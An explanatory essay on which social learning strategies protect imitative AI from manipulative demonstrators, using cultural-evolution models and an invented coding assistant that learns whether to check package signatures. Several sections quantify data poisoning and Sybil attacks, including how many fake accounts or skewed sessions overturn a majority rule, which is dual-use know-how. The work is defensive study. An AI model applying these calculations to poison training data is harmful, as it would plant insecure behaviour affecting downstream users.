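# Which social learning strategies protect imitative AI from manipulative demonstrators

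## How does an AI learn by copying people, and how can a demonstrator mislead it?

Social learning is learning from what others do or say. *Cognitive culture*, a 2011 review by Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, contrasts it with individual learning, which is learning by one's own trial and error. A child can learn to light a stove socially, by watching a parent, or individually, by turning the knobs until a flame appears. Copying often takes less effort, since someone else has already made the mistakes, but copied information can be out of date, wrong for the learner's circumstances, or misleading.

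A social learning strategy is a rule for when to copy and whom to copy. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how skills and beliefs spread as people learn from one another, have been comparing these rules since the 1980s. Much of modern AI also learns by copying people, from robot arms that reproduce an operator's movements to chatbots that learn from human writing. A demonstrator is anyone whose behaviour, advice or recorded data a learner may copy. Some demonstrators are careless or unskilled, and a few want the AI to learn the wrong thing. Whether the rules that help human learners would also protect an AI depends on how each rule works and what it takes to defeat it.

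### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to make a machine copy people. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning, which means training on examples that include the correct answer. Engineers record the situations an expert faces and the action the expert takes in each. Training then adjusts the model to make those recorded actions as probable as possible. In use, the system predicts what the expert would have done in its current situation and does that. Nobody has to write rules or define success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which a person can show far more easily than specify.

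The method has well-known weaknesses even when the demonstrator is honest and expert. The model trains on situations that the expert reached, but an early mistake of its own can put it in one the expert never faced, and the recordings may not show how to recover. Zare and colleagues also describe a problem called causal misidentification, in which the model links an action to something that merely accompanied the expert's reason for it. One standard fix, an algorithm called DAgger, has the expert supply the right action for situations the model encountered. This relies more on the expert's judgement, so it helps only if the expert is trustworthy.

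Language models learn by imitation in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text, and so learns to imitate the people who wrote it. In supervised fine-tuning, it then trains on prompts paired with chosen answers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) places this stage before reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide further training. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. The mathematics assumes the demonstrator is competent, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats each answer in the training set as "a golden answer". The demonstrator can also be another model. *What Broke &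 Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on training language models, has a chapter on turning recorded runs of Anthropic's model Claude into training data for another model.

### A coding assistant and a skipped check

A coding assistant might learn from recorded sessions of software developers at work. Developers build programs largely from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code downloaded from the internet. Many publishers sign their packages by using a secret key to compute a string of characters, called a signature, from the file. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file came from that publisher and is unaltered. The assistant must learn whether to check a package's signature before installing it (the good act) or skip the check (the bad act). Skipping saves a little time and usually does no harm, so a developer who skips can look competent for years.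 Some people who contribute sessions benefit if the assistant skips the check, for instance because they plan to slip tampered packages onto its users' machines.

The assistant is invented, but companies do train on this kind of data. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train its models on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. The data can include code snippets, the suggestions a user accepted or modified, and how the user moved around a project. GitHub had already tried this with sessions from Microsoft employees and reported that developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions. Acceptance measures what developers liked, and a skipped check doesn't necessarily lower it. The change also widens the pool of demonstrators from Microsoft employees, who answer to an employer, to anyone with a free account.

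### Four rules for choosing whom to copy

Under unbiased copying, the learner picks a demonstrator at random and does what that person does, so it adopts each act as often as demonstrators show it. If 60 of 100 recorded sessions show a developer checking the signature, the learner checks with probability 0.6. A population can show this pattern even when every individual thinks hard about the choice. Rendell and colleagues point out that parents agonise over names, yet the popularity of baby names looks just as it would if parents copied at random. Dog breeds follow the same pattern, except that the popularity of Dalmatians jumped when cinemas re-released *101 Dalmatians* and people saw more of the breed than usual. Nobody meant to deceive, but the jump illustrates how a change in what people see can change what they copy.

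A learner has a conformist bias if it adopts the most common act with a probability greater than that act's share of the demonstrations. In the example, a conformist learner would check with a probability above 0.6. An unbiased copier is also more likely to copy a common act than a rare one, so that tendency alone is not conformist bias.

A learner with payoff bias prefers the act that appears to bring the best results. Rendell and colleagues list several versions, including copying the most successful individual and copying only those who do better than oneself. All of them need some record of outcomes. For the assistant, that might be how long an installation took or whether an intruder later got into the system, and these two records would favour opposite acts.

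Prestige bias means preferring demonstrators whom others respect, attend to or copy. An assistant with this bias would give extra weight to sessions from developers with large followings, treating other people's attention as a sign of skill. This is useful when results are hard to see, but it becomes dangerous if attention is easy to manufacture.

Behaviour cloning, as engineers usually run it, already amounts to one of these rules. Write q for the share of sessions that show the check, and let the model give checking a probability p. If the sessions all look alike to the model up to the moment of choice, its average training loss is

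−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

and this is smallest when p = q. A well-trained clone that picks its actions in proportion to its predictions therefore checks 60% of the time, exactly like an unbiased copier. If engineers instead set it to take the most probable action every time, it checks always, which is conformist bias at its most extreme. Neither version contains any term for whether checking is a good idea.

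### Four kinds of bad demonstration

Any session in which a developer skips the signature check is a bad demonstration for the assistant, but developers skip it for different reasons. The most innocent is random error, as when a developer who means to check every signature mistypes a command or forgets once, then gets it right the next day.

Lack of skill is more persistent, because a developer who has never learned how signatures work will skip the check every time. Research on imitation traditionally assumed high-quality experts, but *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails in practice, where expert data are scarce and recordings of mixed quality are plentiful. In robotics, *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compared policies that learned from better and worse teleoperators, people who steer a robot arm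 from a distance. On one task with a 25-second limit, about 62 demonstrations from the worse operators were as useful as 40 from the better ones. A clumsy demonstration was therefore roughly two thirds as useful as a good one on that task, which is a modest loss. But the worse operators were still trying to complete the task, so the figure doesn't show how useful a demonstration is when its author wants the robot to fail.

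An unrepresentative demonstrator is honest and may be highly skilled, but their situation or aims differ from the learner's. For example, a developer can safely skip the check if their company has already verified every package on an internal server. An assistant that copies this developer on someone's home computer makes a mistake. Causal misidentification makes this mistake more likely, because the model can learn to skip the check without learning why the developer does. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (Pérez Velilla and Smaldino, 2026) gives the example of a recent migrant deciding which car to buy. The right choice depends on visa status and access to credit, so it can be a mistake to copy a long-settled neighbour who chose sensibly for themselves. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* includes the same possibility in a model and an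 experiment, in which learners may get a signal of whether the best action for the demonstrators is also the best for the learners.

A manipulator shows or recommends an act because copying it serves the manipulator and not the learner. The manipulator's session can be fast, tidy and expert except for the missing check, so a filter that throws out clumsy work will let it through. Engineers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately placing harmful examples in training data. A single recording of a skipped check fits all four explanations, so to tell them apart a learner needs many sessions from the same person, or some knowledge of that person's circumstances and interests.

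### Why some errors cancel and others do not

We write r for the chance that an honest demonstrator shows the good act. It is below one because of random error, lack of skill and unusual circumstances. We first assume that r = 0.8, that everyone is honest and that mistakes are independent, meaning that one developer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A learner who copies one session at random then gets the bad act 20% of the time. Following the majority of 11 sessions cuts the risk to about 1.2%, and following the majority of 101 cuts it to below one in a billion. The majority is wrong only if more than half of the developers make a mistake on the same point, which is unlikely when mistakes are independent.

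Honesty alone does not produce this effect. Suppose that each demonstration varies around the true average with variance v, and that any two of them have correlation c. The average of n demonstrations then has variance

v[1 + (n − 1)c]/n.

This shrinks towards zero as n grows if c = 0, but if c is positive it never falls below cv, however many sessions the learner collects. For example, developers who all learned from the same faulty tutorial share an error, and adding more of their sessions will not remove it.

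Manipulators who want the same outcome go further and move the average itself. They need not even talk to each other, because a shared interest in skipped checks is enough to make them all show the same act. Let m be the share of demonstrators who are manipulators, and let each demonstrator contribute one session. Honest developers then supply a fraction 1 − m of the sessions, and a fraction r of those show the check. If manipulators show it with probability s, the expected share of sessions that show the good act is

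q = (1 − m)r + ms.

When manipulators always show the bad act, s is zero and q = (1 − m)r.

With r = 0.8 and m = 0.1, q is 0.72. The observed share typically differs from q by about 4.5 percentage points in a sample of 100 sessions, and by less than half a point in a sample of 10,000. The eight-point gap between q and the honest rate of 0.8 doesn't shrink with more data, so a larger sample only gives the learner a more precise estimate of a number that the manipulators have shifted. The learner also can't detect the shift from q alone, because a population with no manipulators and slightly more careless developers (r = 0.72) would produce the same figure.

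The short formula depends heavily on two assumptions, that everybody contributes equally and that manipulators never show the good act. If manipulators are a tenth of the people and each uploads five sessions for every one from an honest developer, they supply about 36% of the sessions, and q drops from 0.72 to roughly 0.51. The second assumption could fail too, because a manipulator facing a learner that keeps track of people's records might check signatures faithfully for months and skip the check for a single package.

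### Models built for honest mistakes

Most mathematical models of cultural evolution have no variable for demonstrators who mislead. Theorists built them to find out when copying beats learning for oneself, given that learning is costly and the world keeps changing. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino similarly describe the formal literature as a study of learning costs and environmental uncertainty. In the early models that *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* summarises, a fluctuating environment keeps individual learning worthwhile. Rendell and colleagues describe a computer tournament between learning strategies in which agents could try something new, perform a known behaviour or observe others performing theirs, but could not put on a false display to mislead onlookers.

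Few models include a strategic deceiver. In Pérez Velilla and Smaldino's model, signs of group membership can lead learners to the wrong behaviour, but these signs are fixed, so nobody can adopt one in order to be copied.

The omission matters because a manipulator, unlike noise, can adapt to the learner's rule. A drought that ruins last year's choice of crop does not depend on whether farmers copy the majority or their most successful neighbour. A manipulator can mislead an unbiased copier by supplying more demonstrations, but must show a conformist learner a false majority, show a learner with payoff bias false results, and gain admirers, real or bought, to mislead one with prestige bias. How well each rule protects a learner depends largely on how hard its cue is to fake, which researchers have no reason to measure in a model without deceivers.

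## Why does copying pay at all, and when does it stop paying?

Copying has limits even when nobody is trying to deceive, because it relies on others continuing to learn for themselves. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled this and found that copying can spread through a population without leaving the average member any better off, a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that culture explains human success.

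### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment sometimes changes. Some snerdwumps learn individually, which takes effort, so their behavior suits the current environment. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes little or no effort. Genes determine which kind a snerdwump is, and the kind that does better leaves more offspring.

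Individual learners do equally well whatever others do, because they consult only the environment. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner. They get recent information without the work of gathering it themselves, so they do better than individual learners and multiply, provided the environment doesn't change too fast. But as copiers become more common, they copy one another more often, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would notice that the environment had changed. The copiers' advantage shrinks as they spread, and they stop spreading when they do only as well as individual learners. Individual learners still do as well as before, so the mixed population does no better on average than one with no copiers. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

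*Model 18*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, works through a version with numbers. An individual learner finds the right act with probability a and pays a cost k for trying, and the right act is worth one unit. In each generation the environment changes with probability e, which makes every act that used to be right wrong. Let x be the share of copiers and q the share of the population that performs the right act. Once q has settled down,

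q = (1 − x)a + x(1 − e)q.

An individual learner earns a − k, where a is the average payoff of the behaviour learned and k is the payoff lost in learning it. A copier avoids that loss and earns (1 − e)q on average, where q is the average payoff of the behaviour available to copy and e is the chance that a change in the environment has made it useless. Mesoudi sets a = 0.5, k = 0.2 and e = 0.1, so the first copier earns 0.45 while individual learners earn 0.3. Copiers then spread until they also earn 0.3, at 83% of the population. If k is halved, they stop at 56%, and if the environment never changes, they take over completely.

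In the 83% case, q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33, so only a third of the population now does the right thing. Average earnings are back where they started because the savings on learning offset this drop. An AI trained on recordings of this population would learn its behaviour without getting those savings.

Rogers claimed that if culture does benefit people on average, the reason must be something the model leaves out. He did not conclude that human culture is useless.

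### Copying first and testing afterwards

It leaves out the fact that the same individual can both copy and learn alone. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a strategy of the same name, in which an individual copies first and tries to solve the problem alone only if the copied solution turns out to be poor. They found that this always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. It is also evolutionarily stable (rival strategies can't invade a population that uses it) unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

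With Mesoudi's parameter values, a population of only critical learners acts correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 33% for the mixture of copiers and individual learners. Average earnings rise from 0.3 to about 0.87. Critical learners use individual learning, which reduces their earnings, only when copying has failed. Unlike pure copiers, they also make discoveries that the next generation can copy.

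All of this depends on the test. In the model, a critical learner always knows whether the act it copied is wrong. The coding assistant from the previous section is in a harder position, because a skipped signature check usually does no harm. Let d be the chance that a test exposes a bad act. A learner that copies at random and then tests will accept a bad act with probability

(1 − q)(1 − d).

In the earlier example, a tenth of the demonstrators were manipulators and q was 0.72. A test that exposes nine bad acts in ten would cut the risk from 28% to 2.8%, but one that exposes only one in a hundred would leave it at 27.7%. Manipulators also choose which bad act to demonstrate, so they have reason to pick one whose harm the learner's test will miss.

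### When people copy an AI that copied them

Rogers' copiers learned from one another, but many people now learn from AI systems trained on what people wrote. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates what this does to a population of 1,000 people. The best act had a 1% chance of changing at each step. Learning individually succeeded about 63% of the time, after a penalty for learning that way. People who knew the best act had a 93% chance of surviving to the next step, compared with 85% for those who didn't. At the end of each step, an AI system adopted the population's current mix of behaviour, which made it an unbiased copier of everybody. Anyone could then copy the AI without a penalty.

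The AI did not change how well adapted the population was on average in the long run. Adaptation was exactly as high as in a population where everyone learned alone, even when Collins and colleagues made copying other people harder or less reliable than copying the AI.

One remedy tested in the simulations was to switch the AI off whenever people had a better chance of learning by themselves. This greatly reduced reliance on the AI but did not change the population's average. Another remedy, critical learning, did raise the average. People looked at the AI's answer and worked the problem out for themselves if the answer was poor. The gain was smaller in a fast-changing world.

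The AI could also learn for itself, as a coding system does when it runs its code through a compiler. When this took little effort, the whole population did much better if the AI usually succeeded. If it often failed, the AI accumulated bad conclusions and the population did worse, unless people were already checking its answers. Some experimental evidence supports the optimistic case. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,155 people solved puzzles whose best route began with losses, which people tend to avoid. Strategies that machines discovered could last in the human population if people rarely found them unaided but could easily learn them and pass them on.

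A simulation in which learning from the AI eroded people's skill had less encouraging results. Each time someone learned from the AI, their success rate at individual learning fell by a tenth, so about seven consultations would halve it. The population then did worse than critical learners who lost no skill. Copying other humans was more demanding but didn't erode skill, and when this was also possible, the population recovered because people gradually switched to it.

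An AI that mirrors the whole population would also mirror any manipulators in it, and would offer their acts to everyone who asked.

### The social learning strategies tournament

Models like these compare two or three strategies at a time, but there are many other ways to mix copying with trial and error. To compare more of them at once, *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd, Cownden and colleagues, 2010) used the computer tournament mentioned in the previous section, an open competition with a first prize of €10,000. Each entry was a rule for choosing a simulated agent's next move.

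The agents faced a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player has many levers, doesn't know the payoff of each, and has to divide the available time between finding good levers and pulling them. This bandit had 100 levers, each standing for a different behaviour. The organisers drew the payoffs from an exponential distribution, so most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones. Each payoff also had a fixed chance of changing in every round, which was 1% in the first stage.

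In each round, each of 100 agents made one of three moves:

- Innovate taught the agent a randomly chosen act it did not yet know, along with that act's exact payoff.
- Observe revealed an act that another agent was performing at that moment, with a noisy estimate of its payoff. Under the first-stage settings the observer had a 5% chance of picking up some other act by mistake.
- Exploit performed an act the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

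An agent earned nothing in a round it spent on Innovate or Observe, so copying gave up as much earning time as innovating. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the act it saw. Agents died at random, living 50 rounds on average. Those with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which normally inherited the parent's strategy, so good strategies spread.

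The organisers received 104 entries, mostly from academics. In the first stage, every strategy met every other in pairs, and each took a turn at invading a population of its rival. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation, and scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. The ten best strategies then competed all at once in a second stage, with 50 simulations for each of 280 combinations of conditions, plus 1,000 more under randomly chosen conditions (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*).

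Discountmachine, a strategy by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, won both stages. Both it and the runner-up learned almost entirely through Observe. The organisers hadn't expected this, since most theory predicted that a mixture of copying and experiment would do best. When they rewrote discountmachine to learn only through Innovate, it came last. In a direct contest with the original, that version established itself only when payoffs had a 50% chance of changing each round.

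Heavy copying alone did not make a strategy successful. The best strategies spent little time on learning of any kind and saved it for when payoffs had dropped, a sign that the environment had changed. Among badly designed strategies, those that copied more had much lower average payoffs.

Rogers' logic still applies to these results, in a different form. Strategies that relied on copying displaced those that mixed copying with experiment, but populations using only a top strategy tended to earn less than those using only a lower-ranked one. Some agents still had to find new acts, and when several strategies were present, the less successful ones did some of this. Copying errors also helped, since an agent that miscopied might stumble on an act nobody was using. When the organisers removed these errors, strategies that learned only by copying could no longer keep their earnings high on their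 own.

### Discounting old information

Discountmachine also kept track of how old its information was. Suppose an agent learned i rounds ago that an act pays w, and it estimates that any payoff has a chance e of changing in each round. The chance that the payoff is still the same is (1 − e)^i. If it has changed, the agent's best guess is the average payoff of all acts, A. The expected payoff is therefore

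w(1 − e)^i + A[1 − (1 − e)^i].

Suppose an agent saw an act yield 20 ten rounds ago, the average act yields 4, and e, the chance that an act's payoff changes in a given round, is 0.05. The chance of no change in ten rounds is about 0.60, so the act's expected payoff is now about 20 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.40 = 13.6. The agent should prefer an act it has just seen yield 15.

The agent had to estimate e from its own experience. According to *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament* (Fogarty, Rendell and Laland, 2012), it divided the number of payoff changes by the number of rounds for which it had known the acts. The runner-up used the same formula. Some other entries discounted at a fixed rate instead. One ignored anything more than 25 rounds old, however stable its surroundings were, and came 34th in the first stage, but another fixed-rate entry came third.

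It is unclear how much the formula contributed to discountmachine's victory. Fogarty and colleagues grouped the entries by how they used memory, and the group that used the past to predict change or discount old information had the highest median score. In the original analysis, however, estimating the rate of change had no significant effect on a strategy's score after accounting for how much and when it copied. The formula may have helped mainly by identifying when it was worth learning again.

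Discounting advice by age helps a learner discard what was once good but is now outdated. It also gives the most weight to the newest advice, which a manipulator can exploit by choosing when to contribute.

### The demonstrator filter

Copying did well in the tournament because the other agents had already selected good acts to perform. An agent playing Exploit earned its payoff from the act it performed, so it usually performed the best one it knew. Observers therefore saw acts that were better than average, whereas Innovate produced an act at random. This demonstrator filter also applies to people, who mostly perform the best act they know. It doesn't require demonstrators to intend to help or copiers to be skilled at choosing among them.

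Suppose the payoffs of acts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The best of two randomly chosen acts then has an average payoff of 1.5, and the best of five has an average payoff of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. Copying a random agent that uses the best of the five acts it knows is therefore worth more than twice as much as trying an act at random. Rendell and colleagues concluded that copying is worthwhile as long as the demonstrators have picked the best of at least two options. To test this explanation, they modified the simulations so that copiers could no longer benefit from the demonstrators' selection, and copying then performed poorly.

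A second tournament, reported by Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, received 51 entries and added a move called Refine, which let an agent spend a round improving an act it already knew. Others could then copy the improved version. While most acts were still crude, strategies that refined selectively had the advantage over a very simple rule of observing once and then repeating that act for life. After enough refinement, almost any act an agent saw was already excellent, so the simple rule could invade a population of the more sophisticated strategies. Miu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people copy so uncritically. On this account, blind copying is reasonable only while the demonstrations are good.

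### Why tolerance of noise is not tolerance of manipulation

Rendell and colleagues also made copying much less accurate by raising both the chance of learning the wrong act and the size of the errors in observed payoffs. The rankings barely changed, and strategies that relied heavily on copying thrived even with extreme error rates. But how well imitation tolerates bad data depends on the kind of error, so this result doesn't show that imitation is robust to bad data in general.

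An agent that miscopied in the tournament acquired a random act. On average that is about as good as what it would have got from Innovate, although the agent might expect too much of it at first. If a fraction f of observations go wrong in this way, and demonstrators show the best of five acts, a copied act is worth on average about

2.28(1 − f) + f.

This is above 1, the value of a random act, for every f below 1. Random error therefore reduces the benefit of the filter but never makes copying worse than trial and error. Mistakes also didn't last long, because an agent that performed a miscopied act immediately learned its actual payoff.

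A manipulator reverses the filter by choosing the act that serves the manipulator, which may also be the one that harms the learner most. If manipulators also know five acts and show the worst of them for the learner, that act has an average payoff of 0.2. With a share m of manipulators, a copied act is worth 2.28(1 − m) + 0.2m, which falls below 1, the expected payoff from trial and error, when m exceeds about 62%. The threshold is this high partly because payoffs in the tournament could not be negative, so a bad act could at worst waste the agent's time. Real acts can do more harm. If manipulators can show an act that loses the learner 20 times what an average act earns, copying at random becomes worse than trial and error once they exceed about 6% of demonstrators. A loss of that size is plausible if, for example, the learner copies skipping a signature check and lets an intruder in.

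These figures are for a learner that adopts whatever it sees. A critical learner, which tests an act and drops it if the results are poor, would do better, but only if the loss shows up during the test.

*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (2015) notes that several research groups have found people in laboratory experiments copying less than they should to maximise their payoffs. One possible explanation is that people are used to demonstrators who are less honest than the tournament's agents, so copying less might be a sensible habit even though it is a mistake when demonstrators are that honest.

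The first tournament also did not test whether copiers can protect themselves by choosing their demonstrators. Its agents could not identify one another, so no strategy could use prestige, avoid an agent that had misled it or track who was reliable. In one version of the second tournament, strategies could choose whom to observe based on each candidate's age, total earnings, number of offspring and number of times observed, a rough measure of prestige. Miu and colleagues concentrated on refinement and reported this version mainly for comparison. The information strategies received contained random errors around the true values, but no agent could exaggerate its earnings or how often it had been observed.

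## When does following the majority protect a learner?

A learner can watch several demonstrators and copy the majority instead of copying one at random. This filters out many honest mistakes, and it also protects against manipulators as long as more than half of the demonstrators still perform the good act. If fewer than half do, the learner would do better to copy one at random.

### The rule of three

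Suppose a learner watches three randomly chosen demonstrators and does what most of them do. All three show the good act with probability q³. Exactly two show it with probability 3q²(1 − q), because any one of the three could be the exception. The learner therefore adopts the good act with probability

q′ = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = q + q(1 − q)(2q − 1).

Under unbiased copying, q′ would equal q, so the last term is the effect of the majority rule. It is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below, which makes the graph of q′ against q S-shaped. The gain is largest, at just under ten percentage points, when q is about 0.79.

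Larger samples make the curve steeper. For an odd number N of independent demonstrators, the chance that most of them show the good act is the sum of

C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(N − i)

over every i greater than N/2, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i demonstrators out of N. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, use this formula to show that conformity only exaggerates a bias that already exists. It is also the mathematics of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right with the same probability, the majority of a growing group becomes almost certain to be right when that probability is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong when it is below.

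### Adding manipulators

Suppose a share m of demonstrators always show the bad act and the honest ones show the good act with probability r. As before, a randomly chosen demonstrator shows the good act with probability q = (1 − m)r. The majority rule helps only while q is above one half, so m must be below 1 − 1/(2r). This limit is 0.375 when r = 0.8 but only about 0.17 when r = 0.6, so far fewer manipulators are needed to overturn the majority when honest demonstrators are less skilled.

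The table gives the learner's chance of adopting the good act when r = 0.8.

| Share of manipulators | Copy one at random | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 70% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Following the majority of a large sample almost completely removes the manipulators' influence when they are a fifth of the demonstrators, but almost guarantees the bad act when they are half. In the second case, a learner that copied a demonstrator at random would have avoided the bad act 40% of the time. The learner can't tell from the votes which situation it is in, because a clear majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

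The limit is stricter when learners go on to become demonstrators, as happens when an AI system's output ends up in later training data. Suppose that each generation of honest demonstrators learned by the rule of three from the generation before, that nobody learns individually, and that a fixed share m of every generation manipulates. The honest share showing the good act, r, then stays level only if

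r = 3(1 − m)²r² − 2(1 − m)³r³,

which has a solution above zero only when m is at most one ninth. With m = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.8, r climbs to about 0.93 and stays there. With m = 0.2 it falls to 0.70, 0.59, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.15 over five generations, even though the rule helped the first generation of learners. Unbiased copying does worse still, since r then shrinks by a factor of 1 − m each time and any permanent group of manipulators eventually eliminates the good act. Larger samples raise the limit above one ninth, and so does individual learning, which keeps bringing the good act back.

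### Fake identities and shared sources

All of this treats m as a fact about people, but a learner counts accounts. Suppose that 60 honest developers each contribute one session to the coding assistant's training data, and that 48 check the package's signature while 12 skip the check. One person who opens 36 fake accounts and uploads a session from each that skips the check brings the vote to 48 against 48. A 37th account wins it. In general, n honest contributors can expect to withstand fewer than

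n(2r − 1)

fake ones. Computer security researchers call this kind of attack a Sybil attack.

The cost of the attack is the number of fake accounts needed multiplied by the cost of one convincing identity. If each account requires a verified identity that costs $50 to fake, the 36 accounts needed for a tie cost $1,800. If a script can open free accounts, the attack costs almost nothing, even against ten times as many honest developers. The attack is easier still if the learner counts sessions instead of contributors, because eight accounts with five sessions each then outvote the honest majority.

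A manipulator may not need fake accounts if the honest votes depend on one another. Suppose that 99 developers each learned about signatures from one of three tutorials, with 33 developers per tutorial, and that each tutorial has an independent 80% chance of recommending the check. If the developers follow their tutorials, the majority is right about 90% of the time, which is no better than if only three people had voted. A manipulator who writes one of the tutorials controls the votes of 33 developers who would pass any test of identity or honesty.

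Following the majority also creates dependence of this kind. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* points out that people who form opinions by listening to others become more alike, which undermines the independence that made the crowd worth consulting. In earlier models, nearly everyone ended up following the crowd and did no better than individual learners, much as in Rogers' paradox. This model avoids that outcome by having people prefer to listen to original opinions. That preference could restore some independence among honest people, but a learner that favours unusual opinions also gives more weight to a lone manipulator.

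### When the majority is right for somebody else

Unrepresentative demonstrators do less damage than manipulators. Suppose that there are two acts, that a share u of demonstrators are in a situation where the opposite act is best, and that everyone shows their own best act with probability r. Then

q = (1 − u)r + u(1 − r),

which stays above one half until u reaches one half, however skilled the demonstrators are. Their mistakes sometimes happen to help the learner, whereas a committed manipulator never shows the good act.

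If most demonstrators differ from the learner, the learner should do the opposite of the majority. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* tested whether people would. In its first experiment, 70 demonstrators chose repeatedly between two urns, one with three red balls and one blue, the other with three blue and one red. They earned points for drawing one of the colours and could learn from the results. Another 76 people, the learners, saw only the final choices of five demonstrators at a time. The researchers told them whether they would earn points for the same colour as the demonstrators or for the other one. In about 91% of rounds, most of the five demonstrators had chosen the urn that was best for them. The learners followed the majority when the winning colours matched and the minority when they differed, and did equally well in both cases.

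A second experiment withheld this information from 87 new learners. Most ignored the demonstrators' choices, although they had no other evidence, and only 11 always followed the majority. Ignoring the choices was reasonable, because the colours were equally likely to match or differ and no way of using the choices could improve a learner's expected earnings.

Outside a laboratory, learners rarely have perfect information about how similar demonstrators are to them. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, varied the quality of this information in an experiment with 302 participants in Pune, India, 236 of them social learners. A signal indicated whether the demonstrators were playing the same version of a game as the learner, and the researchers told learners whether it was right one, five or nine times in ten.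 A signal that is right one time in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten if the learner reverses it, so when such a signal indicated "same", learners should have copied the minority. Participants adjusted to the signal and its reliability, but they did especially well in the simplest case, when they followed the majority of demonstrators who were reliably similar to them.

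Adjusting for similarity therefore solves a problem, but it also gives a manipulator something new to fake. Bellamy and colleagues discuss outsiders who imitate a group's costly or painful signs of membership in order to exploit its cooperation. Making the majority seem different from the learner could be even more useful to a manipulator. If the coding assistant concludes that most developers work in unusual conditions and that it should copy the minority instead, a handful of bad sessions is enough to mislead it, because those sessions are already in the minority.

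### How people respond to majorities

The most famous experiments on conformity used false majorities. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after actors in the room had all given the same wrong answer. *The illusion of conformity* (Dubois, 2026) reports that people made mistakes less than 1% of the time when alone, but more than a third went along with the actors. So some people will follow a planted majority against the evidence of their own eyes. But the experiments don't show a conformist bias in the strict sense. Efferson and colleagues replotted data from groups with one to 15 actors and found that the proportion of people who gave the wrong answer was always smaller than the actors' share of the group.

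To measure the bias directly, Efferson and colleagues had 70 students in Zurich choose repeatedly between a red and a blue technology, whose payoffs averaged about 38 and 30 points. Thirty of them saw their own payoffs and could learn from them. The other 40 saw only how a group of five such learners had just chosen, for example three red and two blue. The researchers then estimated a number D for each person, where the chance of choosing the majority's colour is

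(1 − D) × (the majority's share) + D.

D measures how strongly someone follows the majority, from zero for an unbiased copier to one for someone who always follows it. Among the 28 people who reported afterwards that they usually followed the majority, D was 0.38, so they would follow a four-to-one majority about 88% of the time. The other 12 largely ignored the choices they saw. Stronger conformists earned more because the people they followed were improving. The share choosing the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points over each block of 25 rounds. On average, following the majority never harmed anyone, so the experiment could not show whether people would stop if it did.

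In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments with 255 people in total. In two of them, participants first answered a question themselves, such as whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles, and rated their confidence. They then saw the answers of up to 12 others and could change their minds. They were more likely to switch to the majority's answer when the majority was closer to unanimous and when they had been unsure of their own. In the shape-matching task, the S-shaped response appeared only when there were many demonstrators and the participant had little confidence. Even then, only majorities well above one half had a disproportionate effect.

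This caution partly protected participants, because their confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Morgan and colleagues also proved that a larger consensus is more likely to be correct if the demonstrators decide independently and do better than chance, but manipulators can break both conditions.

Real choices often involve more than two options. In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) asked 74 people to pick the longest of two to six lines, see what the rest of their group had picked, and answer again. Of these participants, 97% showed some conformist bias. When there were two lines, people chose a given line half the time if about 75% of the others had chosen it. When there were six, 35% was enough. This makes sense for honest votes, because 35% is well above the roughly 17% that guessing would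 produce.

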